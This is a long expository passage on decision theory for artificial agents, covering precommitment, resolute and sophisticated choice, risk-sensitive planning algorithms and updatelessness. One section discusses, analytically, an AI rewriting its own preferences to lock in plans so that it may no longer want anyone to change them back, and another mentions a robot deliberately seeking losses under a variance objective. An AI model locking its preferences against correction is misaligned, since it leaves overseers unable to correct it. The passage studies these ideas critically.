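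*Dynamic Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimisation* (2019) therefore treats the precommitted policy as a benchmark, which an investor can follow if creditors hold them to it by contract. *Time-Consistent Asset Allocation for Risk Measures in a Lévy Market* (2023) solves a market model numerically and finds that the equilibrium investor tends to be more cautious than the precommitted one over long horizons. Over short horizons, the two differ little under a mean-variance objective, but with a penalty based on value at risk (the loss that the investor exceeds only with a given small probability), the equilibrium investor takes noticeably more risk.

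An agent can follow the precommitted policy without resolve or a contract if it is given a different objective. *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025) notes that the same policy is the time-consistent solution for an investor who minimises the squared shortfall from a fixed wealth target. In the two-round example the target is 6.25, and the investor always stakes one fifth of the distance to it. After a win of 3.75 the distance is 2.5 and the stake is 0.5; after a loss of 1.25 the distance is 7.5 and the stake is 1.5. This investor maximises expected utility and is never tempted to deviate. However, the target depends on the bets on offer, so a designer would have to calculate a new one for each problem.

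The same work warns that equilibrium policies can behave oddly when CVaR replaces variance. The investor then resets the shortfall threshold at every date to fit their current wealth, which may be far from their earlier wealth.

### Learning an equilibrium policy

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually assume that the rest of the current best plan will still be best later. This assumption fails with a variance penalty, so an algorithm must either learn a precommitted policy or search for an equilibrium. *A non-zero-sum game with reinforcement learning under mean-variance framework* (2025) takes the equilibrium approach for investors who must learn how the market works while they trade.

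Guo, Huang and Yu (2026), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, offer a more general method. In continuous time, they call a policy an equilibrium if any change to it for a short interval, followed by a return to it, brings no positive gain per unit of time as the interval shrinks. Their algorithm alternates between two steps. The first holds fixed a set of functions that predict the outcomes of the agent's later behaviour, adds them to the reward, and improves the policy as if the problem were an ordinary one. The second corrects the predictions to match the new policy. When neither step changes anything, the agent's present choices are the best response to what it will actually do later.

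In a mean-variance investment problem with a known solution, the learned policy was close to the true equilibrium after 10,000 episodes. In a second test, which used non-exponential discounting, the learned policies varied notably more from run to run than in the corresponding problem with exponential discounting. Both tests were simulated financial problems with few variables, so they provide little evidence about whether the method would work for a general-purpose agent.

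An agent with no final step cannot reason backwards from the end. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) adds a bonus for randomness in the agent's choices to study when such problems have an equilibrium and how to compute one. Together these methods let engineers train agents to make sophisticated choices, at least in small problems. They don't remove the drawbacks of sophisticated choice, since an agent at an equilibrium may still value a way to bind its later choices or avoid a forecast.

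### Rewriting oneself as precommitment

A person who wants to be bound needs something external, such as a rope, a contract or a savings plan. An AI system that could edit its own code might instead change its preferences or build a successor with better ones. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) summarises an argument, which goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that an advanced AI will rewrite itself until nobody can exploit it, because changing oneself is easier for software than for people and an advanced AI will usually have an incentive to become harder to exploit. This reasoning suits a sophisticated agent, because the agent can rewrite itself now. The variance-penalising agent, for example, should be willing to give up any amount below 0.35 before the toss to replace itself with a version that takes B on tails.

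Bales finds it unclear whether we should expect such self-modification. One reason for doubt is that a repaired successor may serve its maker badly. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make a successor with transitive preferences, it must leave out at least one of these three, and the successor might end up preferring A to C. Such a successor will pay to exchange C for A. Its maker prefers C to A, so from the maker's point of view it has spent money to make things worse. (Bales assumes that the maker cares about which outcome occurs and not about who brings it about.)

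A maker with cyclic preferences will be dissatisfied with whichever of the three results it gets, so the example is not a decisive objection. But a similar problem arises without cycles. The exponential utility function closest to the variance penalty satisfies all the axioms, yet an agent that maximises it takes A on tails. If the variance-penalising agent built that successor, it would get the gamble it values at 4.80, which it would have had without any repair. It wants a successor that follows its present plan. Adding the single instruction "take B on tails" would achieve this and leave every other violation of Independence in place.

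An agent's incentive to rewrite itself is therefore an incentive to lock in its current plans, and only sometimes to adopt the axioms. Bales also has broader doubts about whether protection from exploitation is worth what an AI must give up for it. Self-binding does not always come from a conflict with a later self. Armstrong's robot blocks its own move in order to reduce its penalty, although it would have kept to its plan anyway.

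Strotz's explanation of why people seldom precommit also applies to software. An agent that does not know which choices it will face cannot write an instruction for each in advance, and a general change to its preferences will be wrong for some of those choices. Ulysses had a crew who could untie him once the ship had passed the sirens, but an agent that has rewritten its preferences may no longer want anyone to change them back.

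## The case for resolute choice

An agent that pays for a lock, refuses a forecast or rewrites its own code treats its later self as an opponent. Defenders of resolute choice think this misjudges their relationship. The later self can see what the earlier self planned and why, and it usually shares most of the same aims. If both do worse by choosing separately, they have a reason to cooperate, which would make the lock unnecessary.

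### A bargain between selves

McClennen built a theory of rational choice on this idea. In *Resolute Choice in interaction*, Lotito gives an example in which an agent can stop or go on at each of three steps. Stopping at the first step gives outcome d, at the second c, and at the third b. Going on at all three gives a. At the first and third steps, the agent ranks the outcomes b, a, d, c, from best to worst, but at the second step it ranks them a, d, c, b.

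A sophisticated agent sees that it would stop at the third step and get b. At the second step it likes b least, so it would stop there and get c. At the first step it prefers d to c, so it stops immediately and gets d. Yet all three selves prefer a to d. A resolute agent gets a, which requires its second self to go on in the expectation that the third will too, and its third self to pass up b, its favourite.

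According to McClennen, an agent can plausibly choose resolutely when a failure of resolve would leave both its earlier and later selves worse off. The coin-toss tree meets this condition. On tails, the variance-penalising agent chooses between A (4 for certain) and B (8 or 2). The resolute agent takes B, which is worth 3.2 to its later self. The sophisticated agent pays 0.2 to lock in B, which reduces that value to 3.0. The earlier self, before the toss, also does better with resolve, since its position is worth 5.15 if the agent is resolute and 4.95 if it is sophisticated.

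If nobody offers a lock, there is no bargain. The sophisticated agent then takes A on tails, which is worth 4.0 to its later self. Resolutely taking B would raise the value before the toss from 4.80 to 5.15 but leave the later self with 3.2. If the agent takes B anyway, its later self is obeying the earlier self rather than cooperating with it. Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017), in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, call this version of resolute choice "dictatorship of the root", where the root is the start of the tree, and distinguish it from a compromise among all the selves.

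Etchart-Vincent gives two reasons to expect an agent's successive selves to cooperate. They cannot hide their intentions from one another, which rules out bluffing, and separate people, who are far less closely connected, often cooperate. McClennen assumes only that the selves have some interests in common, not that one unchanging self persists through time. Lotito finds that, for some patterns of preference, two different outcomes are both better for every self than the outcome of sophisticated choice. The selves then also need a way to settle on one of them.

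McClennen also holds that a principle of rationality binds an agent only if violating it makes the agent pursue its goals less effectively than it could have. The sophisticated agent wastes 0.2 by respecting separability, while the resolute agent violates it and wastes nothing, so by this test separability is not a requirement of rationality.

### Risks already borne

In McClennen's account, the resolute agent's later self still passes up an option it would prefer if it faced the choice afresh. Machina (1989) argues in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* that an agent that violates Independence need not be tempted by such an option.

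Machina objects to the step in the usual argument where, after the coin lands tails, the agent ignores the heads branch and applies its original formula to what remains. This is safe for an expected utility maximiser, whose preferences within one branch never depend on another. But the preferences of an agent that violates Independence do depend on other branches, so requiring it to ignore them imposes, in a phrase of Machina's that Etchart-Vincent quotes, "a dynamic version of the very separability that non-EU maximizers reject".

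Machina's agent therefore still applies its formula to the whole original gamble, including the parts that can no longer happen. On tails it compares "12 on heads, A on tails", worth 4.80, with "12 on heads, B on tails", worth 5.15, and prefers B as it did before the toss, even though A alone is worth 4.0 and B alone 3.2. The risk of missing the 12 has passed, but having borne it still affects the agent's preferences.

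In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one gift and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. The coin favours Abigail, and Benjamin asks for another toss. If the mother ignored the past, she would agree, since she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the gift outright. She refuses because Benjamin has already had his chance.

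Her refusal seems right, but the reason may be fairness rather than risk in general. If a defender of expected utility describes the outcome as "Abigail gets the gift after a fair toss", the mother violates no axiom. A similar reason is harder to find for the variance-penalising agent. Machina's version of that agent takes B on tails if the lost heads prize was 12, and A if it was 8. Two robots with identical options would act differently because of prizes that neither can now win. Machina shows that separability is not a neutral premise in an argument for Independence. Showing that unrealised prizes *should* matter takes a further argument, which will depend on what the agent cares about.

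Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental rationality without separability*, makes this dependence central. The strongest argument for separability is that agents without it end up badly off by their own standards. Thoma thinks this argument fails whether the agent's attitudes to gambles are among its ends or only help it choose means to good outcomes. If the variance penalty is only a means, the agent's ends are the same after the toss as before, and it can keep to the plan it judged to serve them best. If the agent dislikes variance for its own sake, taking A on tails serves one of its ends at that moment, and its final payments don't fully measure how well it has done.

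### One dollar more, whatever happens

Jaffray's urn-and-coin example shows the benefit of resolve when there is no lock or exploiter. The agent knows the share of red balls but not how the rest split between black and yellow, so it dislikes betting on black or yellow alone. It can take the mixed ticket immediately, or wait for the coin to land and then bet on a colour.

| Plan | Value before the toss | Value once the coin has landed |
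|---|---|---|
| Take the mixed ticket | $34.33 | $21 |
| Wait, then bet on red | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Wait, then bet on black after heads, yellow after tails | $35.33 | $22 |

The third plan always pays a dollar more than the mixed ticket, but a sophisticated agent takes the ticket because, if it waited, it would switch to red after the toss. A resolute agent waits, bets on black or yellow as planned, and gets the extra dollar. McClennen's condition holds here too, since the bet is worth $22 to the later self and the ticket would have been worth $21.

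Changing the tree shows how this violates separability. Suppose the only alternative to red after tails is now another bet on black, and the mixed ticket pays nothing. Betting on black after both heads and tails no longer covers the unknown proportion, so the best plan from the start is to bet on red each time. The resolute agent now bets on red after heads, where it bet on black in the first tree, even though only its options after tails have changed.

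### Finding the best plan

A resolute agent first has to find its best plan, and backward reasoning may miss it. Backward reasoning relies on Bellman's principle that each part of an optimal plan is optimal from the point where that part begins. The principle fails in the coin-toss tree, where the best plan includes B on tails, but B is not the best choice for an agent that starts at the tails node.

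The agent could instead compare all plans from the start, but the number of plans grows very quickly with each added round. The three-round tree from the previous section had 16,384 plans and 42 choice points. A fourth round raises these to about 1.07 billion plans and 170 choice points, and a fifth to about 4.6 billion billion plans and 682 choice points.

For some objectives no efficient general method is known. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) proves that finding a plan with a high enough mean and a low enough variance is NP-hard, so a fast method for all such problems would also solve a large class of famously difficult ones. In the proof, the process has a one-half chance of ending at once with a total of zero. Otherwise the agent is given a series of numbers and must add or subtract each one, so the variance is zero only if the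 additions and subtractions cancel. With 3, 5 and 8 the agent can add the first two and subtract the third, but with hundreds of large numbers it may be very hard to tell whether any combination works.

How hard it is to find the best plan depends on the objective. Gilbert and Spanjaard study skew-symmetric bilinear preferences, a family that can include cycles. Finding the best plan for these preferences is NP-hard if the agent must choose definite actions, but takes polynomial time if it may randomise. Weighted expected utility belongs to this family and is easy to optimise with or without randomising, yet it still allows Allais's pattern of preferences. It scores a plan by a ratio of two expectations, E[u]/E[w], where w is positive. To check whether any plan scores above t, one can reason backwards to maximise E[u − t·w], which is an ordinary expected utility. One then adjusts t until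 no plan beats it.

### Jaffray's rules for cooperating selves

Jaffray looked for methods that keep some of the speed of backward reasoning without requiring complete obedience from later selves. The mildest is justifiable choice, in which each self promises only that it will take an action from some undominated plan. The agent deletes all other actions from the tree and then makes a sophisticated choice in what is left. A plan counts as dominated here if another does at least as well in every case and better in at least one.

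Finding every undominated plan is usually hard, so Jaffray proposes generating a sample of them. The agent assigns positive probabilities to the possible events, uses ordinary backward reasoning to find the plan with the highest expected gain, and repeats this with different probabilities. It keeps the actions that occur in at least one of these plans.

Justifiable choice protects the agent from money pumps, because refusing to pay leaves it with the same opportunities plus the fee. For a similar reason, the agent never pays to avoid information. The rule stops the agent from buying a dominated plan, but it doesn't give the agent the better plan it wanted. In the coin-toss tree, the rule deletes the lock, since taking B without the fee is always 0.2 better. The agent then takes A on tails, so its position before the toss is worth 4.80, compared with 4.95 with the lock. In the urn example,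 the agent gives up the mixed ticket, worth $34.33, and ends up betting on red, worth $33.33.

The rule can even fail to prevent domination. Jaffray gives an example with eight possible states, and a simpler one works with the variance penalty. An agent chooses between two doors:

- Behind the left door a coin lands. Whichever way it lands, the agent chooses between 4 for certain and an even gamble on 8 or 2.
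- Behind the right door another coin lands. On tails the agent gets 4.1. On heads it chooses between 4.1 and a gamble that pays 14 with probability 95% and 4 otherwise.

Behind the left door the agent would take 4 each time. Behind the right door it would take the gamble on heads, because the gamble is then worth 12.55. Judged from the start, though, that plan is worth only 3.91, because it might yield 14 or about 4. The agent therefore goes left and gets 4, although going right and always taking 4.1 would have given it more in every case. The promise does not rule this out, because each action on its own belongs to an undominated plan, even though taking 4 in both cases does not. Taking 4 after heads is part of "4 after heads, gamble after tails", and taking 4 after tails is part of the reverse plan.

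Jaffray's stronger procedure prevents this by choosing among whole plans. It starts with the same sample of undominated plans and works backwards through the part of the tree they cover. At each point it allows only continuations that belong to a plan in the sample, and chooses among them using the agent's real preferences. The agent cannot combine "4 after heads" with "4 after tails" because no plan in the sample contains both.

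This assumes that a later self will accept any sacrifice to avoid domination, which Jaffray considers unrealistic. A final version sets a limit ε₀ on how much each self will give up compared with the best continuation it knows it could get. The procedure can then fail, because every plan on the list may require some self to give up more than ε₀. The same comparison also gives a way to measure how much resolve a plan needs. The later self gives up 0.8 by taking B on tails, and $11.33 by betting on black in the urn example. The precommitted investor who has lost nine rounds must stake about 38 instead of 1, which gives up about 700 by the investor's own formula.

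Later algorithms develop both versions of resolute choice. Several use rank-dependent utility, which weights a result's probability according to how the result ranks among the others. *Computing rank dependent utility in graphical models for sequential decision problems* uses a branch-and-bound search to look for the best plan as judged from the start. The search discards groups of plans once it can show that none beats the best plan found so far. According to Gilbert and Spanjaard, Nielsen and Jaffray (2006) instead remove every plan that would be far from optimal at some later point, then choose the best remaining plan as judged from the start.

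Jeantet, Perny and Spanjaard, in *Sequential Decision Making with Rank Dependent Utility*, seek a compromise between a plan's value at the start and the agent's temptation to leave it. They measure how much each self loses compared with its own favourite plan and choose the plan that minimises the largest weighted loss. In the coin-toss tree without the lock, the earlier self loses 0.35 under "A if tails" and the later self loses 0.8 under "B if tails". With equal weights, the agent takes A. It takes B only if the earlier self's loss is weighted more than about 2.3 times as heavily as the later self's.

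### Remembering a running total

For tail risk and variance, an agent can find its best plan by backward reasoning after all if it remembers two things: how much it has earned so far and a reference number that it fixed at the start. For CVaR at level α, the method starts from the formula

CVaR_α(X) = max_b { b − (1/α) · E[max(b − X, 0)] }.

For a fixed threshold b, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below b. This objective is an expected utility of the final total, so Bellman's principle holds once the running total is part of the state. The agent solves this problem for different values of b and keeps the best solution. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity (2026)* credits the method to Bäuerle and Ott (2011).

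In the coin-toss tree with α = ½, 10 is one of the best thresholds at the start. On tails, A falls short of 10 by 6, while B falls short by 2 or 8, an average of 5. The agent therefore takes B, as planned. If it chose its threshold again on tails, it would pick 4. It would then take A, because A never falls below 4 and B falls short of it by an average of 1.

Variance works in a similar way. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, replace the true mean with a fixed number m, the pseudo mean, and use the identity

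E[X] − λ · E[(X − m)²] = E[X] − λ · Var(X) − λ · (E[X] − m)².

The left-hand side is an expected utility for any fixed m, and the last term on the right is zero when m equals the plan's mean. Their algorithm finds the best plan for a given m, resets m to that plan's mean, and repeats. Suppose it starts with "A if tails", whose mean is 8. With m = 8, A scores 0.8 on tails and B scores 1.4, so the algorithm switches to B and resets m to the new plan's mean, 8.5. B still scores higher, at 0.75 to A's −0.05, so the algorithm stops there.

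Xia and Yu prove that the process converges to a local optimum, a plan that small changes cannot improve. In their experiments, it found the best overall plan for investment and queueing problems, but only local optima for an inventory problem. Remembering the total does not remove the difficulty that Mannor and Tsitsiklis identified, because an agent that adds and subtracts many large numbers can reach an enormous number of different totals. Mannor and Tsitsiklis do give algorithms that work well when the rewards are small whole numbers.

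Researchers have since extended the method to other objectives:

- *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion (2025)* adds a target to the state and minimises the probability that the final total does not exceed it.
- *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming (2025)* tracks the whole distribution of future rewards as well as a running statistic of past ones. This covers many risk measures, and the work tests a deep reinforcement learning agent built on the idea.
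- *Decoupling Time and Risk (2026)* applies this approach to more general forms of discounting.
- *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control (2026)* uses the accumulated cost to restore backward reasoning for risk measures of the final total.
- *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback (2026)* does the same for CVaR when an agent learns its rewards from human feedback, some of which is corrupted.

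In *Risk-averse decision strategies for influence diagrams using rooted junction trees*, Herrala, Terho and Oliveira (2024) turn the choice of a whole plan, with CVaR as an objective, into an integer programming problem that standard optimisation software can solve.

Learning remains harder than for ordinary rewards. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* notes that the usual form of the method makes rewards sparse, so researchers often have to cap rewards or design a special training schedule. Xia and Yu also describe Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's approach, in which the state is a probability distribution over all the states the agent might be in. This approach, which resembles Machina's proposal to keep unrealised branches in view, makes the plan time-consistent but takes far too much computation in practice.

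An agent that stores a threshold or a pseudo mean no longer needs an effort of will to be resolute. It takes B on tails because B scores higher by the standard it stored. But if an engineer restarts it on tails and it calculates a new reference number, it takes A. A sophisticated agent could restart without this problem.

### Taking 8 when 10 is on offer

The same variance penalty can produce a plan that nobody should want an agent to carry out. Suppose the agent gets nothing if the coin lands heads and chooses between 8 and 10 if it lands tails. Planning to take 8 gives an even chance of 8 or 0, with a mean of 4 and a variance of 16, so the plan is worth 4 − 3.2 = 0.8. Planning to take 10 gives a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so that plan is worth 5 − 5 = 0. The resolute agent therefore adopts the first plan and, if the coin lands tails, takes 8 even though it could take 10.

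In this tree, the agent that cannot keep to a plan does best. A naive agent makes the same plan, abandons it on tails and gets 10. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would take 10, so it would pay any fee below 0.8 to have that option removed.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe the general problem with agents that weigh mean against variance. If such an agent earns unexpectedly much early on, it may deliberately seek losses later to bring its total closer to the average. A delivery robot with this objective might plan to leave parcels at the depot in the afternoon if it has a lucky morning, and resolve would make it carry out that plan reliably.

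Jaffray's rules would exclude "8 if tails", because "10 if tails" dominates it. But they would not exclude it if the alternative to 8 paid 10 with probability 99% and 7.9 otherwise, because that alternative could pay less than 8 and so wouldn't dominate it. Before the toss, the plan to take the alternative is worth about 0.01, so the agent still plans to take 8.

CVaR never ranks 8 above 10 in this way. At level ½ it ranks the two plans equally, because the worst half of each consists of zeros, and at any higher level it ranks 10 above 8. Defenders of resolute choice can therefore keep their rule and reject the variance penalty. They cannot use resolve to defend the penalty, because a resolute agent only carries out the plan it ranks highest. The penalty would have the same fault even if the agent chose its whole plan in a single step, so no rule for carrying out plans could correct it.

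### Updatelessness

Writers on AI alignment discuss a related idea called updatelessness, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009 with updateless decision theory. An updateless agent follows the policy that was best according to the probabilities it held before it observed anything. Like a resolute agent, it violates separability and may choose an option that looks worse from its current position.

The usual examples involve a reliable predictor. Suppose it tosses a coin and, on tails, asks the agent for $100. On heads it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ · 10,000 − ½ · 100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. Once the coin has landed tails, paying just costs the agent $100, but an updateless agent still pays because paying was the better policy before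 the toss.

In one variation, the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays ends up $9,900 ahead whether the coin lands heads or tails, while one that always refuses gets nothing. As in Jaffray's urn example, one policy beats another by a fixed sum whatever happens, but an agent can follow the better policy only if it considers branches other than the one it is in.

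The conflict has a different source, however. The agent that faces the predictor can be an ordinary expected utility maximiser, and its plan conflicts with its later preference because its choice on tails affects, through the prediction, what it would have received on heads. In the trees that McClennen and Machina discuss, a choice on tails has no effect on what happens on heads. Only the agent's own ranking of gambles connects the two branches, and an expected utility maximiser has no conflict.

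Resolute choice also differs from updateless choice in requiring the agent to have actually made a plan. Suppose engineers first switch on the variance-penalising agent after the coin has landed tails. A resolute agent has no earlier plan to keep, so it takes A. An updateless agent whose initial probabilities cover the toss works out what it would have planned beforehand, even though it did not exist then, and takes B.

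This makes the choice of starting point more important. A resolute agent is bound by a plan it made with the knowledge it had at the time. The designer of an updateless agent must choose its initial probabilities, and poor ones can affect everything it does afterwards. Updatelessness also doesn't correct a bad objective. An updateless agent with the variance penalty also takes 8 when 10 is on offer, even if both options are already available when it is first switched on.

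## Can an agent carry out a plan it no longer prefers?

The benefits of resolve all depend on what the agent does when it is tempted to abandon its plan. In the coin-toss tree, this happens when the coin lands tails. The variance-penalising agent planned to take B (8 or 2), but B is now worth 3.2 to it, while A (4 for certain) is worth 4.0. McClennen argued that an agent gains by being the kind that takes B. Gustafsson finds six accounts in the literature of what such an agent would be doing, and rejects all of them as replies to money-pump arguments.

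| Form of resolute choice | What happens on tails | Does the agent take B? |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It prefers A and takes B anyway | Yes |
| Revision | Adopting the plan has changed its preferences, so it now prefers B | Yes |
| Constraint | Adopting the plan has removed its ability to take A | Yes |
| Second-order | It prefers A to B, but also prefers to be steadfast, and this moves it to take B | Yes |
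| Fine-grained | It prefers "B as planned" to "A after planning B" | Yes |
| Conservative | It keeps to a plan unless it prefers something else, and it prefers A | No |

### Acting against a preference

Earlier sections called the counter-preferential agent simply "resolute". Gustafsson objects that the description of an outcome should include everything the agent cares about, so its preference between A and B on tails already takes all of that into account. If it prefers A, it has no further reason to choose B.

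A defender might repeat McClennen's point that the later self is better off with the free plan than with the lock. Gustafsson allows that a comparison like this may be compelling when the agent adopts its plan. But it no longer applies once the coin lands tails, because the alternative to B is now A, which the agent prefers.

Thoma's distinction between outcomes and gambles as ends offers a reply to this objection. In the money pump, paying for the lock looks foolish because the agent ends up with less whatever happens. Taking B on tails looks foolish only because the agent ranks A above B as a gamble, and B may well turn out better. If only outcomes are ends, buying the lock is therefore a mistake but taking B on tails is not. If gambles are also ends, an agent could want certainty so badly that it picks a sure prize over a gamble whose every result is better, and nobody could fault it for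 that or for buying the lock.

Thoma's example of an agent whose only ends are outcomes is the Cookie Monster, which cares only about how many cookies it eats. Neither keeping 40 cookies nor giving them up for an even chance of 100 clearly serves that desire better, so it can lean towards one option and choose the other without frustrating any of its ends.

This is the best defence of counter-preferential choice, but it permits resolve without requiring it. It also permits the agent to refuse the lock, take A on tails, and run the gamble of 12 or 4 that it ranked last, because no other option is better than that gamble in every case. The defence doesn't help people whose tastes change, either. Hammond's addict prefers the outcome of carrying on to the outcome of stopping, so stopping goes against an attitude to outcomes. For an artificial agent, the defence applies if the designer added the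 penalty only as a means to something else, such as delivering more parcels, but not if the designer wanted steadiness for its own sake.

### Changing the preference or removing the option

Under the revision approach, the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan. The variance-penalising agent could do this by storing the pseudo mean of its best plan, as in Xia and Yu's algorithm. It would then take B on tails because it prefers B.

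Gustafsson answers that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". If agents must change their preferences to avoid a loss, the original preferences still look irrational. He adds that revising one's preferences is an act missing from the original tree. Anyone who adds it can also put a price on it. If revision costs c, deducted from every result, the agent's position before the toss is worth 5.15 − c. That beats the lock's 4.95 only if c is below 0.2. At any higher price the agent buys the lock, as it did before.

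One reply is that the agent keeps its ranking of whole plans from before the toss and carries out the top-ranked plan. It only stops reapplying its formula to the options that remain. A designer who cares about the ranking of plans may well regard that as a repair. But giving this reply means granting much of what Gustafsson wants, because an agent still faces the problem if it keeps both the ranking of plans and the new ranking it forms when the coin lands tails.

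In a 2026 online debate about the Independence axiom, a critic of resolute choice combined the two objections into a dilemma: at the tempting moment, the agent either acts against its preferences or has replaced them. A defender answered that some agents have a single, unchanging preference about their whole path through the tree. The defender's example, an agent that maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth, is a poor one. As another participant pointed out, such an agent maximises the expected logarithm of its final wealth, which is an expected utility, so it has no conflict to resolve. The general idea is more promising and is close to Machina's, that an agent that still ranks whole gambles after the coin lands tails has not changed its mind.

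The constraint approach holds that an agent which has adopted a plan can no longer depart from it. Gustafsson thinks this is mistaken about what the agent is able to do, since someone who has decided to refuse an offer can still accept it, even if they never will. And if adopting a plan did remove the other options, it would amount to a free lock, which is again a move that the original decision tree does not contain.

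The point about ability is weaker for software. A controller could work out its plan before the toss, store the instruction "B if tails", and run it without comparing A with B again. A decision tree that shows a choice on tails would then be inaccurate, and nobody could sell the controller a lock to commit it to B. The controller would keep its 0.2, but Gustafsson's argument against its preferences would still hold, because it needs only a possible situation in which the agent cannot bind itself for free.

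### Describing the outcomes differently

On the second-order approach, the agent still prefers A to B, but this is outweighed by a preference about its own conduct, such as a preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson replies that the axioms apply to overall preferences, which should already include whatever outweighs the preference for A. Some programs do have two levels, with one component scoring the options and another deciding whether to act on the scores. But the two components together determine the program's overall preference, and we need a description of the options that makes sense of that preference.

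The fine-grained approach supplies that description by counting whether the agent kept to the plan as part of the outcome. The agent can then prefer A to B in general and still prefer "B as planned" to "A after planning B". On tails, it is therefore not tempted to switch to A, and choosing B does not go against its preferences.

The problem with redescribing outcomes is that it can make any behaviour consistent. For any agent in a finite decision tree, we can label each outcome with the tree and with every choice and chance event that led to it. We can then assign a utility of 1 to the outcomes that the agent's own way of choosing can lead to, and 0 to all the others. The agent now maximises expected utility, whatever it does. On this description, the professor who paid $60 to get back to contract A preferred "A after three trades" to "B after two". The variance-penalising agent no longer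 violates Independence either, because "4 when I might have had 12" is a different outcome from "4 for certain", and so its rankings before and after the toss concern different prizes. Thoma discusses the extreme version of this move, which includes the whole gamble in the description of each possible outcome, and uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's name for it, global individuation.

Defenders of expected utility often use a milder redescription for Allais's gambles. Someone who turns down a sure million and wins nothing is also disappointed, which is a worse outcome than winning nothing without the disappointment. One participant in the 2026 debate suggested testing this explanation by giving the money to a charity and making sure the chooser never finds out how much it received. Disappointment can then play no part, yet at least one respondent would still have chosen in Allais's pattern.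 Thoma makes a similar point by imagining an agent that cares only about money but still has Allais's preferences.

Thoma concludes that redescription needs limits, because without them we misdescribe what agents care about and distinguish so many outcomes that a theory of choice has hardly any structure left. Thoma does not say where the limits should lie, but Gustafsson proposes that we treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Under this rule, Machina's mother can presumably distinguish "Abigail gets the gift" from "Abigail gets the gift after a fair toss", because it is reasonable to care about fairness. But "B" and "B as planned" count as the same outcome, in Gustafsson's view, because the agent's reasons for planning B no longer apply once the coin has landed, and having made a plan is not a further reason.

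An agent might instead refuse the lock because it dislikes being exploited. It has not yet lost anything before the toss, so this does not look like the sunk-cost fallacy. Gustafsson replies by reasoning backwards from the choice after tails. Nobody can exploit the agent at that point, so its dislike of exploitation gives it no reason to take B, and it will take A. Since it knows this before the toss, it should regard the free plan as already lost. Refusing the lock would only leave it with a gamble worth 4.80 instead of one worth 4.95.

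Gustafsson acknowledges that this goes beyond purely formal decision theory, because it restricts what an agent may care about. Somebody who values reliability for its own sake can reject the restriction, and a designer can ignore it by writing that preference into the reward. Suppose the agent earns a bonus of 1 for any result it reaches by following its original plan. The bonus adds 1 to every plan, so it doesn't change how the agent ranks them before the toss. On tails, B is now worth 4.2, while A, which would break the plan, is still worth 4.0, so the agent takes B willingly.

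The agent will also give up no more than the bonus to keep a plan. In an earlier tree, the variance penalty led a resolute agent to take 8 when 10 was available. With a bonus of 1, keeping that plan gives the agent 9 and breaking it gives 10, so it breaks the plan. Any bonus between 0.8 and 2 has both effects, but a designer would have to know the trees in advance to choose one. The designer must also fix when the plan counts as made. Otherwise the agent can adopt "take A" after the coin has landed and collect the bonus for following it.

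### What agents should do and what they will do

The conservative approach is the least demanding, since the agent never has to act against a preference. It does not help the variance-penalising agent in the coin-toss tree, which strictly prefers A on tails. The approach matters mostly for agents with preferential gaps, which are pairs of options where the agent prefers neither and would still prefer neither if one were slightly improved.

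Gustafsson does not see what would be irrational about departing from the plan. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, or between A and a slightly worse version of B. It plans to take A, passes up B, and then has to choose between A and the worse version of B. When it made its plan, its only reason to avoid the worse version was that it could have B instead. That reason no longer applies, because B is no longer available.

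Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, defends a policy of this kind in the online post *There are no coherence theorems*. He criticises a common argument that advanced AI agents will avoid dominated strategies and will therefore behave like expected utility maximisers. Thornley argues that this does not follow, because an agent with incomplete preferences can also avoid dominated strategies by never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down.

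Gustafsson objected in the comments on the post that the policy gives up separability and is the conservative approach under another name. He added that wanting to avoid money pumps is not enough reason to choose the policy, since an agent can also avoid them by having complete preferences.

In the comments on *there are no coherence theorems*, Thornley replied that Gustafsson had defended the wrong principle. Gustafsson's version of separability concerns which choices are rational. Predicting how AI systems will behave requires a different version, the claim that the choices of sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not depend on parts of the tree they can no longer reach. A single such agent that followed Thornley's policy would make that claim false. Thornley also noted that most people let the past influence their choices, and that artificial agents may be better than people at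 remembering what they turned down.

Gustafsson was not persuaded, because he saw no reason why the view that only what lies ahead matters should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. Memory was irrelevant to his objection, which was that a remembered option gives the agent no reason to refuse what it can have now. He added that many people may simply be irrational. Thornley was prepared to grant that the agent has no such reason, but maintained that advanced agents might still follow the policy.

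Thornley seems right that we can't predict how advanced agents will behave from a norm of rationality without a further premise, such as that training or self-correction will push them towards what is rational. But the claim is only that these agents might follow the policy. That is enough to block the inference that they must have complete preferences, though it leaves open how likely they are to follow the policy.

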